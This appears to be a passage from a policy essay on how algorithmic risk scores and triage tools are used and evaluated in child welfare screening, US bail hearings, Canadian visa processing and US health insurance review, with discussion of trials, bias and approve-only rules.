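Caseworkers themselves made the critics' best point, which is that the county collects more data on poorer families. A family with private insurance can see a private therapist without creating a county record, while a poorer family with the same problem uses a public clinic and gets one. Each investigation then adds to the file. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites researchers who argue that this builds heavy surveillance of some families, and arbitrary decisions about them, into the tool. Dropping public assistance from the inputs only partly helps, because records of public health care or jail may also reflect poverty. The county has replied that for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families without benefits had. Cheng and colleagues quote this reply and a supervisor's answer that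 other records linked to poverty could still raise the score.

Defenders of the tool can point out that workers see the same records with or without it. Before 2016, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, call workers had hundreds of pieces of information about a family but little guidance on how to use them. The county could not tell whether a worker had looked at the records. Workers never learned what happened to the families, whether or not they had recommended an investigation, so they had little chance to improve. A family's treatment could depend on which worker took the call. Removing the score would leave any bias in the records and let each worker decide privately how to weigh them.

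Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps in investigations and removals narrowed after the county introduced the tool. They analyzed reports, rather than individual children, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving a Black child were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving a white child. That gap fell by 3.3 points, mostly among families with high scores. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. Differences between workers in how they treated Black and white families also shrank. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool. Their estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else changed the gaps at the same time, and the trends before 2016 are consistent with it.

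Children in one group may need help more often, so a smaller gap is not automatically better. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore checked for mistaken investigations and missed cases, and found fewer of each among both Black and white children. But they defined a mistake by whether the child was later removed from home, so this check depends on the same proxy as the tool.

Each side has identified a real problem, and the solutions need not conflict. The county could tell workers how their past cases turned out, which would help them judge both the score and their own habits. It could also check whether families with private health care come to harm more often than their scores predict.

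### A trial that followed children to hospital

The Colorado trial comes closest to measuring what matters. Grimon and Mills worked with a large county where teams of about five social workers discuss each report. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their scores shown to the team or hidden from it. The tool's designers had also led the work in Allegheny, and two of them run the research programme that includes the trial.

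The tool used family history, not the new allegation, to estimate the chance of a child's removal from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a 15 meant 14% and a 20 meant 48%. Teams could see these percentages but seem to have discussed only the scores, and 15 out of 20 sounds much worse than 14%.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also did better by 0.05 standard deviations on an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment. These results are encouraging but uncertain. The injury result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The index result was significant (p = 0.046), but the researchers had chosen only the six components in advance, not how to combine them. Visits that doctors explicitly coded as maltreatment are rare, and the difference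 in those could easily be due to chance.

Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool. In both groups, families with high scores were hardly more likely to be investigated than those with low scores, so the tool did not work by directing investigators to high-scoring families. Teams with the tool did, however, shift investigations towards children who were later harmed. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's past, so they could discuss what had changed and what the caller was now alleging. The gains were greatest in complicated cases.

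This fits the distinction, drawn earlier for the Spanish police, between how great a risk is and how much protection would reduce it. Among the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little. A team can take this into account, unlike a fixed threshold. Grimon and Mills estimate that people using the score did better than the tool would have alone. The law did not allow them to test the tool alone, so this estimate relies on modelling.

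The injury result amounts to 34 fewer admissions per 1,000 children. Suppose the score changed the decision for 200 of those 1,000, adding 100 investigations and dropping 100 others. If dropping investigations did no harm, each added one would have had to prevent about a third of an admission, twice the average per child in the comparison group. This is possible if teams found children in exceptional danger, and the largest improvement was among the worst-affected 1%. But that is only about 47 children, so a few unusual cases could have changed the result considerably.

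The trial's findings about race are less certain. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, and this difference almost disappeared when teams had the tool. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

### The tool in 2025 and 2026

Allegheny County was still using the tool in October 2026, according to its website. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who finished revising their paper that May, describe the third version, from 2019, as the latest. *The Number That Knocks* (2026), by the campaigning newsletter Project Milk Carton, says that a federal inquiry into whether the tool discriminates against disabled people has been open since 2022, with no published findings.

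Other places may soon adopt similar tools. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union found that 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare. Project Milk Carton reports that in July 2026 the federal government closed applications for a $6 million programme to pilot them, with up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 for state, territorial and tribal agencies. The Colorado design would suit these pilots. An agency could show the scores for a random half of families and compare hospital records afterwards. Several agencies together would have enough children to settle whether the fall in injuries was real.

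## Bail hearings in the United States

Like Allegheny County's call workers, many American judges receive a risk score, but they use it to decide whether someone should wait for trial at home or in jail. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge may release the person on a signed promise to come back. The judge may instead set cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court to get out, and can add conditions such as drug tests or monitoring. People who can't pay stay in jail although no court has convicted them. Fresno County's *Public Safety Assessment* explains that the US Constitution requires release to be the norm and detention a limited exception.

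Bail decisions partly depend on predicting whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. The judge also has to decide how high these risks must be to justify jailing someone the law presumes innocent, and no prediction can settle that second question.

Legislatures have already decided part of what judges should consider at bail hearings. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that Arizona and Iowa tell judges to consider, among other things, both the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk of a new crime, while New York told them to consider only the risk of missing court. A New York judge who kept a man in jail purely to prevent a burglary was weighing a risk the legislature had left out.

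### Nine facts and three scores

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the charity Arnold Ventures created in 2013, is a common source of these forecasts. It separately scores the risk of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. The scores depend on nine facts about the person's age, current charge and record, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the group that helps courts use the PSA. The court-date score uses only four: a charge already pending at the time of the arrest, any earlier conviction, missed hearings in the past two years, and missed hearings before that. Age affects the new-arrest score, but it affects the violence score only when a person aged 20 or younger faces a current violent charge.

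Each fact adds points, much as in VioGén's formula, but the PSA's points are public. The totals become scores from 1 to 6 for missed hearings and new arrests, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. The PSA does not use race, gender, jobs or family ties, although judges often hear about the last two from the defence.

*PSA Requirements* (2022), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, prohibits courts from combining the three scores into one. This is a good rule, because somebody would have to decide how many missed hearings are as bad as one violent crime, and people reading the combined score could not see that decision. Local officials must write a table, the Release Conditions Matrix, that matches the scores to conditions of release. Because officials in different counties make different choices, the same scores may lead to a recommendation of release in one county and cash bail in another.

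According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the PSA's designers collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 places but could use only about half, because in the others the person had been in jail or the records were incomplete. Nobody can observe whether someone jailed for the whole pretrial period would have come to court. The designers therefore learned about risk from people whom judges had considered safe enough to release.

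### A program against New York's judges

The strongest evidence for letting a machine make the forecast comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used machine learning on New York City bail cases and simulated what would have happened if their program had chosen whom to jail. It could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime.

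The headline figures for "crime" count missed hearings. The program predicted failure to appear in court, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study. The researchers reported that every category of crime, including violent crime, would also have fallen. For simplicity, they considered only release or detention and left out bail amounts.

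The main difficulty was the same gap that the PSA's designers faced. Suppose the program would release a man whom a judge jailed. His record may look like those of people who came back to court, but the judge may have heard him say that he was leaving the state. If the researchers had assumed that he would come back too, they would have overestimated how well the program worked.

The researchers got around much of this problem because the courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 miss court, so jailing 100 more people prevented 30 missed hearings. The program then picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. The researchers know whether each of the 900 came to court, so they can count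 the missed hearings the program would have prevented. If 50 of the program's 100 had missed court, 100 missed hearings would remain, 20 fewer than under the strict judge with the same number of people in jail.

This method can only test a program that is stricter than a lenient judge. The headline figures also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate outcomes for these people from released defendants with similar records, so the exact percentages depend on how much judges learned in court that was not in the records. The percentages also apply only if the program's decisions take effect, but in practice judges receive a score and may ignore it.

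### When judges receive the scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of giving judges Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation only in even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and might hear from the lawyers on both sides. The trial included cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but the published results cover only 1,891 first arrests from its first year.

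The judge released people on a signature in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA and 705 of 948 with it. Imai and colleagues also saw signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men. They treat this evidence as only suggestive. If the effect is real, a tool with no information about gender widened a difference between men and women because of how the judge used it.

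A later trial in four Utah counties had a different result. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe 9,855 first arrests in which judges decided from files alone, with no hearing and no lawyers. The table sets their figures beside those for Dane County, which come from a reanalysis by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

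| Share of cases | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge set bail although the PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge released although the PSA recommended against it | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In Dane County, when the recommendation and the judge's decision differed, the recommendation was usually harsher. In Utah, the judges were far harsher than the recommendation, and seeing it moved them slightly towards release. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Both trials fit that description, but an extra five releases per 100 arrests would matter a good deal to the people released.

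Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the Dane County decisions had become more accurate. Randomisation let them answer this without knowing what people in jail would have done if released. Because chance decided which cases came with a PSA, people who would stay out of trouble if released should make up about the same share of both groups. The judge releases some of these people, who can be counted from the records, and sets unnecessary cash bail for the rest, who can't be. The two shares add up to about the same total in each group, so if the first is ten percentage points higher in one group, the second must be about ten points lower.

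In the 2020 paper, 52.4% of people in cases without the PSA were released on a signature and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1% in cases with it, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share released and then arrested again fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Each group had fewer than 1,000 cases, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In their fuller analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for missed hearings, new crime or new violent crime.

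They also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation. The county would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, with no clear reduction in the number of people wrongly released. Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each error is. For violent crime, the judge was clearly preferable if one unnecessary bail order was at least 0.35 times as bad as one wrongful release. For missed hearings, the threshold was 1.63.

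Someone who thinks a violent crime is twice as bad as an unnecessary bail order should therefore prefer the judge. But many people would say the crime is ten or twenty times as bad, and at those ratios neither option is clearly better in the data. The researchers used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. They also tested the county's recommendations, which depend on its matrix as well as on the forecasts. A more lenient matrix might have avoided much of the unnecessary bail with the same scores.

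They also gave the same facts about each person to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too recommended more unnecessary bail than the judge set. Llama 3 did not see the police officer's account, and newer models are much more capable, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full file.

### Which judges should overrule the algorithm

An average can hide large differences between judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a place where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. They developed quasi-experimental methods to compare each judge's overrides with the algorithm, again allowing for the missing outcomes of detained people. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no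 better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

This does not necessarily contradict the Dane County result, where following every recommendation did worse than the judge. The two studies covered different places and algorithms, and Angelova and colleagues evaluated the overrides rather than whole caseloads. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that seeing the PSA did not make the Dane County judge better at deciding when to depart from it.

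A court could give judges feedback on their past overrides, or ask judges with weaker records to get a colleague's agreement before overriding. Banning overrides altogether would also lose the good ones made by the best tenth of judges. Before taking any of these steps, the court would need to know that a judge's overrides were mistakes. The study measures accuracy by misconduct before trial, so an override made for another lawful reason could count as an error.

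### Two judges and thirty days in jail

Suppose a man's trial is 30 days away and jail would certainly stop him from committing a new crime. Let *p* be the chance that he commits one if released, *C* the number of days in jail that would be as bad as the crime, and *n* the number of days he would spend inside. A judge should detain him if

*p* × *C* > *n*

Judge Adams and Judge Baker both estimate *p* at 20%. Adams thinks the crime would be as bad as 300 days in jail for someone who may be innocent, while Baker thinks it would be as bad as 100. Judge Clark agrees with Baker about the harm but overestimates the risk:

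| | Estimated risk | Harm of the crime | Expected harm of release | Harm of detention | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 20% | 300 days | 60 days | 30 days | detain |
| Baker | 20% | 100 days | 20 days | 30 days | release |
| Clark | 40% | 100 days | 40 days | 30 days | detain |

Adams and Baker are both right by their own standards. Adams should detain anyone whose risk is above 10%, and Baker should detain anyone above 30%, so they will disagree about everyone in between, however good the forecasts become. Clark has made an error, and an accurate score could correct it. A court's records would show only that Adams and Clark detained the man and Baker didn't.

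Over many cases, Adams will jail more people than Baker, but both should jail the highest-risk people first. If a judge regularly jails people with a 15% risk and releases people with a 40% risk, no single value of *C* can explain it. This is why the New York simulation is good evidence of error. When Kleinberg and colleagues kept the number of people in jail the same, the program improved results by jailing different people, which a general preference for strictness or leniency can't explain.

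Still, a judge might have good reasons for such a pattern. Thirty days in jail may do more harm to a single parent than to someone with no dependants. The judge may fear a violent crime from one defendant and only a missed hearing from another, or know something that isn't in the records. The economist Ashesh Rambachan studied the New York cases with a model that allows judges to have their own aims and extra information. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is a minimum, so the other judges may make such mistakes too, though their decisions could have another explanation.

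Fear of blame is another possible explanation. If Baker releases a man who then attacks someone, the news may report the attack and name Baker. If Adams detains a man who would have been harmless, nobody finds out, including Adams. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50%. Albright suggests that this was because judges could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. If so, some of these judges had been detaining people to protect their own reputations, which is neither a prediction error nor a defensible view about public safety.

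### Who should set the weight

Whether the man in the example goes home depends on whether chance assigns him Adams or Baker. He could fairly object, since neither judge's view of *C* has anything to do with him. Leaving aside whether a defendant is owed a human decision, this is a good reason for a public body to set one weight for all judges. A legislature is better suited to this than a software designer or a single judge, because voters can remove its members and both defendants and victims can argue their case in public.

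Counties also have some claim to a say, because a county that can supervise people well after release may need to detain fewer of them. But supervision affects *p*, the risk after release, more than how bad a crime or a day in jail is. The legislature could therefore set a range for *C* and let counties work out how to apply it in their own courts.

The Release Conditions Matrix already sets a common weight for missed hearings and new crimes against time in jail, although it doesn't express that weight in days. Imai, Jiang and colleagues found that Dane County's recommendations might be too severe unless the county considered missed hearings and new crimes sufficiently serious. Officials elsewhere could do a similar calculation before they adopt a matrix, and publish the weight it implies. They might find that the matrix treats one missed hearing as being as bad as several weeks in jail,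 which they could otherwise have agreed to without noticing.

Judges would still need discretion over facts that the matrix leaves out, such as the single parent's children. When they depart from the common weight because of something about the defendant, they could record the reason. If their only reason is that they think the legislature has undervalued public safety, they should try to persuade the legislature to change the weight instead.

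### Ranking people by what bail would change

Most risk scores estimate what will happen if the judge releases somebody. They don't estimate what will happen if the judge sets bail, so they can't show how much bail would help. Imai, Shin and colleagues propose "triage scores", which take account of both. They sort people into four types:

- safe: no new arrest either way
- preventable: a new arrest only after release
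- backlash: a new arrest only after cash bail, perhaps because it cost the person a job
- hopeless: a new arrest either way

A risk score adds together the preventable and the hopeless, since both would be arrested after release. The reduction in arrests from setting bail is the share of preventable people minus the share of backlash people. The two measures can rank defendants in opposite orders, as in this invented example of two groups of 100 people:

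| | Safe | Preventable | Backlash | Hopeless | Arrests if all released | Arrests avoided by bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| Group B | 68 | 22 | 2 | 8 | 30 | 20 |

A judge who ranks by risk would set bail for Group A first, although bail would achieve four times as much in Group B. The same reasoning applied to VioGén, where patrols might prevent more attacks on women at lower risk than on those at higher risk. Imai (2026) draws a parallel with medicine in *Triage Score*, a talk on this work. Napoleon's surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey treated the worst wounds first, while modern triage gives priority to the patients who would benefit most.

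Nobody can tell which type a particular person is, because each person gets only one decision. Researchers can estimate the average effect by comparing similar people who received different decisions, but only if they know everything that influenced the judge. Utah suits the method unusually well because the judges decided from files that the researchers also obtained. In Imai's preliminary results, rules based on triage scores were more lenient than those based on risk scores. He and his colleagues plan to test such scores in a trial.

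Ranking by benefit still requires a value judgement. Setting bail for everyone in Group B avoids 20 arrests but burdens 70 people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. The method lets a court count this burden as a separate cost, called regret. With only two options, the court could reach the same decisions by adjusting the ordinary costs, but regret can change the decision when the judge chooses between release, low bail, high bail and detention.

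Cash bail raises another problem, because much of its effect on new arrests presumably comes from keeping people in jail who can't pay. It changes little for a rich defendant, who pays and goes home, but a poor defendant with the same risk stays in jail. A court that ranked people by how much cash bail would reduce arrests could therefore impose it mainly on the poor. The case for ranking by benefit is much stronger when a court is allocating something helpful, such as drug treatment or transport to the hearing, because being chosen makes the defendant better off.

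## Visa applications and medical claims: machines that may approve but not refuse

Software may decide that someone applying to visit Canada is eligible, but only an officer may refuse them. California has a similar rule for health insurers, whose software is not allowed to turn down treatment as medically unnecessary. Both are *approve-only rules*, which let a machine grant a request but leave every refusal to a person. How well such a rule protects people from being refused by a computer alone depends on what happens to the requests the machine doesn't approve.

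### How Canada sorts visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has used models to sort online visitor visa applications since 2018. It began with applications from China and India and added a third model for the rest of the world in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* (2026), a briefing note for the minister.

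An applicant must be both eligible and admissible. Eligibility includes whether the visitor has enough money and will leave on time, while admissibility covers security and criminal record. The models deal only with eligibility. Drawing on released government documents, Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* describes the method used for China. The system first applies rules that officers in Beijing wrote. Such rules remove the complex cases, according to Bellissimo Law Group's brief to Parliament. A decision tree then sorts the rest using either-or questions about the applicant. Software built the tree by searching past applications for combinations of facts that reliably led officers to the same decision.

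If an application falls into a routine group, the system approves its eligibility. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. IRCC found that the system made the eligibility check 87% faster for simple applications. The whole process speeds up by less than that, because an officer still checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The officer can also reconsider eligibility.

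IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two other programmes in which software can approve eligibility and admissibility and make the final decision, so a successful applicant may never need an officer. One is the electronic travel authorisation that most visitors from visa-exempt countries need before flying to Canada, and the other is the emergency scheme for Ukrainians. Officers wrote all the rules for both, without machine learning.

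IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says the department's model-based automation has assessed more than 7 million applications. That total covers several programmes, and not every assessed application was necessarily approved, so it doesn't measure how many visitors benefited.

Canada requires departments to complete an impact assessment for systems like this. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied the assessment for visitor visas. The assessment rated the system at level 2 of 4, which means moderate and reversible effects, and found "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because the system can only approve applications. Only nine of its 65 risk questions required a long answer. In a separate review, Canada's National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept decision trees because they are easier to explain.

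IRCC is less clear about whether the software makes decisions. The minister's press secretary said that "AI plays no role in decision-making on immigration applications", according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026). But IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes tools that make "some decisions", using rules partly generated by machine learning. Approving someone's eligibility is a decision, even if an officer can reverse it. The press secretary's statement is more defensible if it refers only to refusals.

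### Why refusals go to a person

IRCC argues in its strategy that AI lacks ethical judgement and that applicants are entitled to a meaningful explanation. These are reasonable grounds for involving a person, but they apply to approvals as well. The argument for treating refusals differently is that a wrong refusal has different consequences from a wrong approval.

A wrong approval is often easier to correct than a wrong refusal. An officer may notice the problem during the admissibility check, border staff can question the visitor on arrival, and an insurer that pays a claim by mistake can audit it later. A wrong refusal harms one person, who may live abroad, not understand the reason and be unable to afford a lawyer.

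The worked example from the section on medical scans suggests that an approve-only rule can add little expected loss. For a visa office, the missed harm is admitting someone who breaks the rules, and the wrong action is refusing someone who wouldn't. If the office treats a missed harm as the worse mistake, the machine refuses 20 of the 1,000 cases on its own. Under an approve-only rule, people would review those 20 too, and the total expected loss would rise only from 138 to 140. The rule adds more loss when a machine could confidently refuse a large share of requests. Canada's visitor visas probably suit the rule well, since the National Research Council noted that refusals were a relatively small part of the data.

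### Who gets the quick approval

An approve-only machine can still affect who gets refused. Suppose two countries each send 1,000 applicants who all deserve a visa, and that officers wrongly refuse 8% of the deserving people they examine. The machine approves 600 people from country A, because they resemble past successes, but only 200 from country B:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
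| Approved by the machine | 600 | 200 |
| Examined by officers | 400 | 800 |
| Wrongly refused without the machine | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongly refused with it | 32 | 64 |
| Wrongly refused with it, if officers become warier | 48 | 96 |

In the fifth row, applicants from both countries are better off than before, but those from B are twice as likely as those from A to be wrongly refused. In the last row, officers know that the machine has already approved the easy applications, and they wrongly refuse 12% of the deserving applicants they see. Applicants from B are then worse off than they were without the machine, even though it never refuses anyone.

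IRCC has taken some precautions against this. It trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, and according to the impact assessment, officers don't see the system's rules or analysis. For visitor records, which let people extend a stay, IRCC says officers still approve most of the applications the tool passes to them.

An officer who has to check an applicant's eligibility can usually infer that the software didn't approve it. IRCC sends a certain percentage of the applications that the system would approve to full human review instead. If officers can't tell which ones these are, the practice lets IRCC measure the software's mistakes and makes the officers' inference less reliable. But IRCC would have to divert a fairly large share of these applications to weaken that inference much. If the system would approve 400 of every 1,000 applications and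 IRCC diverted 10% of those, they would be only 40 of the 640 that officers review.

The model also learns from officers' past decisions, including unfair ones. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes a 2022 parliamentary inquiry into study permits for French-speaking Africans, whose approval rate had fallen as low as 27%. The committee concluded that racial bias was a factor. This does not show that the visitor visa models are biased, and IRCC says it reviews their rules for discriminatory effects. But if officers have refused one group too readily, a model trained on their decisions will automatically approve fewer of its members and send more of them to those same officers.

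Applicants whom the software doesn't approve will probably wait longer. Das and colleagues analysed Reddit posts about Canadian visas, including one from an applicant who reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. People who are unhappy about a delay are more likely to post, and triage isn't the only thing that affects waiting times. A visitor visa is of little use if it arrives after the wedding the applicant hoped to attend, so a long enough delay has the same effect as a refusal, but no officer has to explain it. IRCC could publish separate waiting times for applications that the software approves and those it doesn't, which would show whether the time officers save is helping the people in the slower queue.

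### Two minutes for each application

Leaving refusals to officers helps applicants only if the officers have time to think. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She believes that once a file is flagged as high risk, officers tend to look for reasons to refuse it. That is the view of a lawyer for people whose applications went badly. She also said that officers' notes had mentioned risk indicators only a handful of times in thousands of cases.

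Some refusals do look careless. A Reddit user in the study by Das and colleagues described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for that part of the journey, but the officer refused him for insufficient assets. In Global News, the lawyer Nalini Reddy described a case in which an officer refused a woman a visa because of her family ties in Canada. Her partner was Canadian, but her children, other family and friends were all in the Philippines. We have only the applicants' side of both stories, and neither shows that the software affected the result.

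The number of immigration cases brought to the Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025, with another 6,600 in the first three months of 2026. Some lawyers partly blame automation, while IRCC says several other factors are responsible. The figures aren't enough to settle this, because they cover all kinds of immigration cases and depend on how many people apply, how many are refused and how many can pay for a lawyer.

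Officers can also refuse people quickly without AI. They use Chinook, a program based on Microsoft Excel that displays many applications in one spreadsheet and can generate standard refusal notes. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and doesn't recommend decisions. Another lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, told Daily Hive about a case in which the refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. The officer may just have saved everything at once. But an approve-only rule doesn't limit how fast a person may refuse, so an office can follow it and still produce poor refusals.

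Yameena Ansari, also an immigration lawyer, said that applicants can't formally challenge how the system classified them, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether triage played a part. IRCC keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud, which is a fair reason not to publish the questions in the decision tree, but a weaker reason not to tell refused applicants that the system sent their application for a full review. The Federal Court held in *Luk v. Canada* (2024) that using algorithms to process applications is not in itself unfair, so a refused applicant would need to show what went wrong in their own case.

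### Britain's visa streaming tool

Britain tried a less protective arrangement. The Home Office's "streaming tool" sorted visa applications partly by nationality and gave each a risk rating, while officials made the decisions. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. According to Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers acted for the council, its arguments included claims that the tool involved unlawful race discrimination and encouraged officials to look for evidence confirming its rating.

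The council also argued that the tool created a feedback loop, in which more refusals for a "suspect" nationality helped keep that nationality on the list. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries would break the rules of their visa. Applicants from the first country get an ordinary check, which catches half of the rule-breakers, so officials refuse 5% of applicants. Applicants from the second get a much closer check, which catches all the rule-breakers but also leads officials to refuse another 4% of applicants who would have kept the rules. The second country's refusal rate is 14%, nearly three times as high, although its applicants are no more likely to break the rules. If the Home Office treats refusals as evidence of risk, the extra refusals caused by the closer check will appear to justify that check.

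The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August 2020, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). It promised a redesign by 30 October that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality (Computer Weekly, 2020). In a statement to BBC News, the Home Office rejected Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people". The withdrawal suggests that the government saw a problem, but it came before a court could rule on whether the tool was lawful.

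Canada's visitor visa models are safer because they don't give officers a risk rating to confirm. But since 2023 IRCC has also used a program that looks for patterns in confirmed cases of misuse, such as forged documents, and flags new applications that may need more checks. This is closer to what the British tool did. IRCC does not pass the program's results directly to the officers who decide, and it uses a two-step process to stop them refusing applicants just because the program flagged them. Learning from proven fraud is also better than learning from refusals, although officers will still find more fraud in the groups they check most.

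### Clinicians and health insurers

American health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on this ground. A licensed doctor or another qualified clinician must make the decision, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

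This rule is stronger than Canada's because it covers delay and specifies what the reviewer must consider, but it sets no minimum time for the review. It also applies only to insurers that California regulates, so it doesn't cover Medicare (the federal programme mainly for people over 65) or the health plans that many large employers fund themselves.

A dispute about the insurer Cigna shows why it matters how long a person spends on each refusal. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a Cigna system checked whether the company accepted each claim's test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that failed the check went to company doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

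Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care, but the patient could still receive the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action against Cigna to continue. Whether or not Cigna broke any law, 1.2 seconds is not enough time to read a medical history, so the doctor's signature gave the patient almost no information beyond the mismatch itself. European courts have also had to consider whether a person really made the decision, in cases about credit scores.

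The dispute about UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. A class action filed in November 2023 alleges that the company used these estimates to cut off care that patients' doctors considered necessary, and pressed staff to keep close to the estimates. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide for planning care, and that its medical directors decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims about breach of contract and good faith go ahead.

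The patients' lawyers also allege that the program has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. They estimate that only 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, 18 of them successful. The success rate of those appeals can't establish the error rate for the other 9,980 refusals, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the low appeal rate does support the main argument for an approve-only rule, because if so few patients appeal, most wrong refusals will stand.

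Payment can also influence the person who refuses. In January 2026 Medicare began a six-state programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which private companies use AI to help review certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. A clinician must make any recommendation against payment, so WISeR formally follows the approve-only rule. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 10%, a company would earn $2,000 for refusing a $20,000 implant, provided the refusal stood, and nothing for approving it.

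Medicare also considers the quality of the reviews and lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like. These measures help, but a flat fee for each review would remove the incentive altogether. Medicare could then have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals with no time limit, and publish how often those doctors disagree with the refusals. The same test would work for Cigna or Canada's visa officers.

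### When approval is the dangerous mistake

In the visa office example, 80 of the 138 units of expected loss came from cases that the machine cleared by mistake. The approve-only rule does not prevent these mistakes. They may also be hard to find, because nobody appeals against getting a visa, and somebody has to follow up any that are found. Canada's Auditor General recently found that IRCC had failed to properly investigate more than 149,000 international students flagged for breaking the rules, according to Western Standard's *Canada’s immigration system grapples with rise in AI-generated asylum claims*. These cases involved students rather than visitors, and the Auditor General didn't blame automatic approval, but the finding suggests that some mistakes that could be corrected in theory are not corrected in practice.

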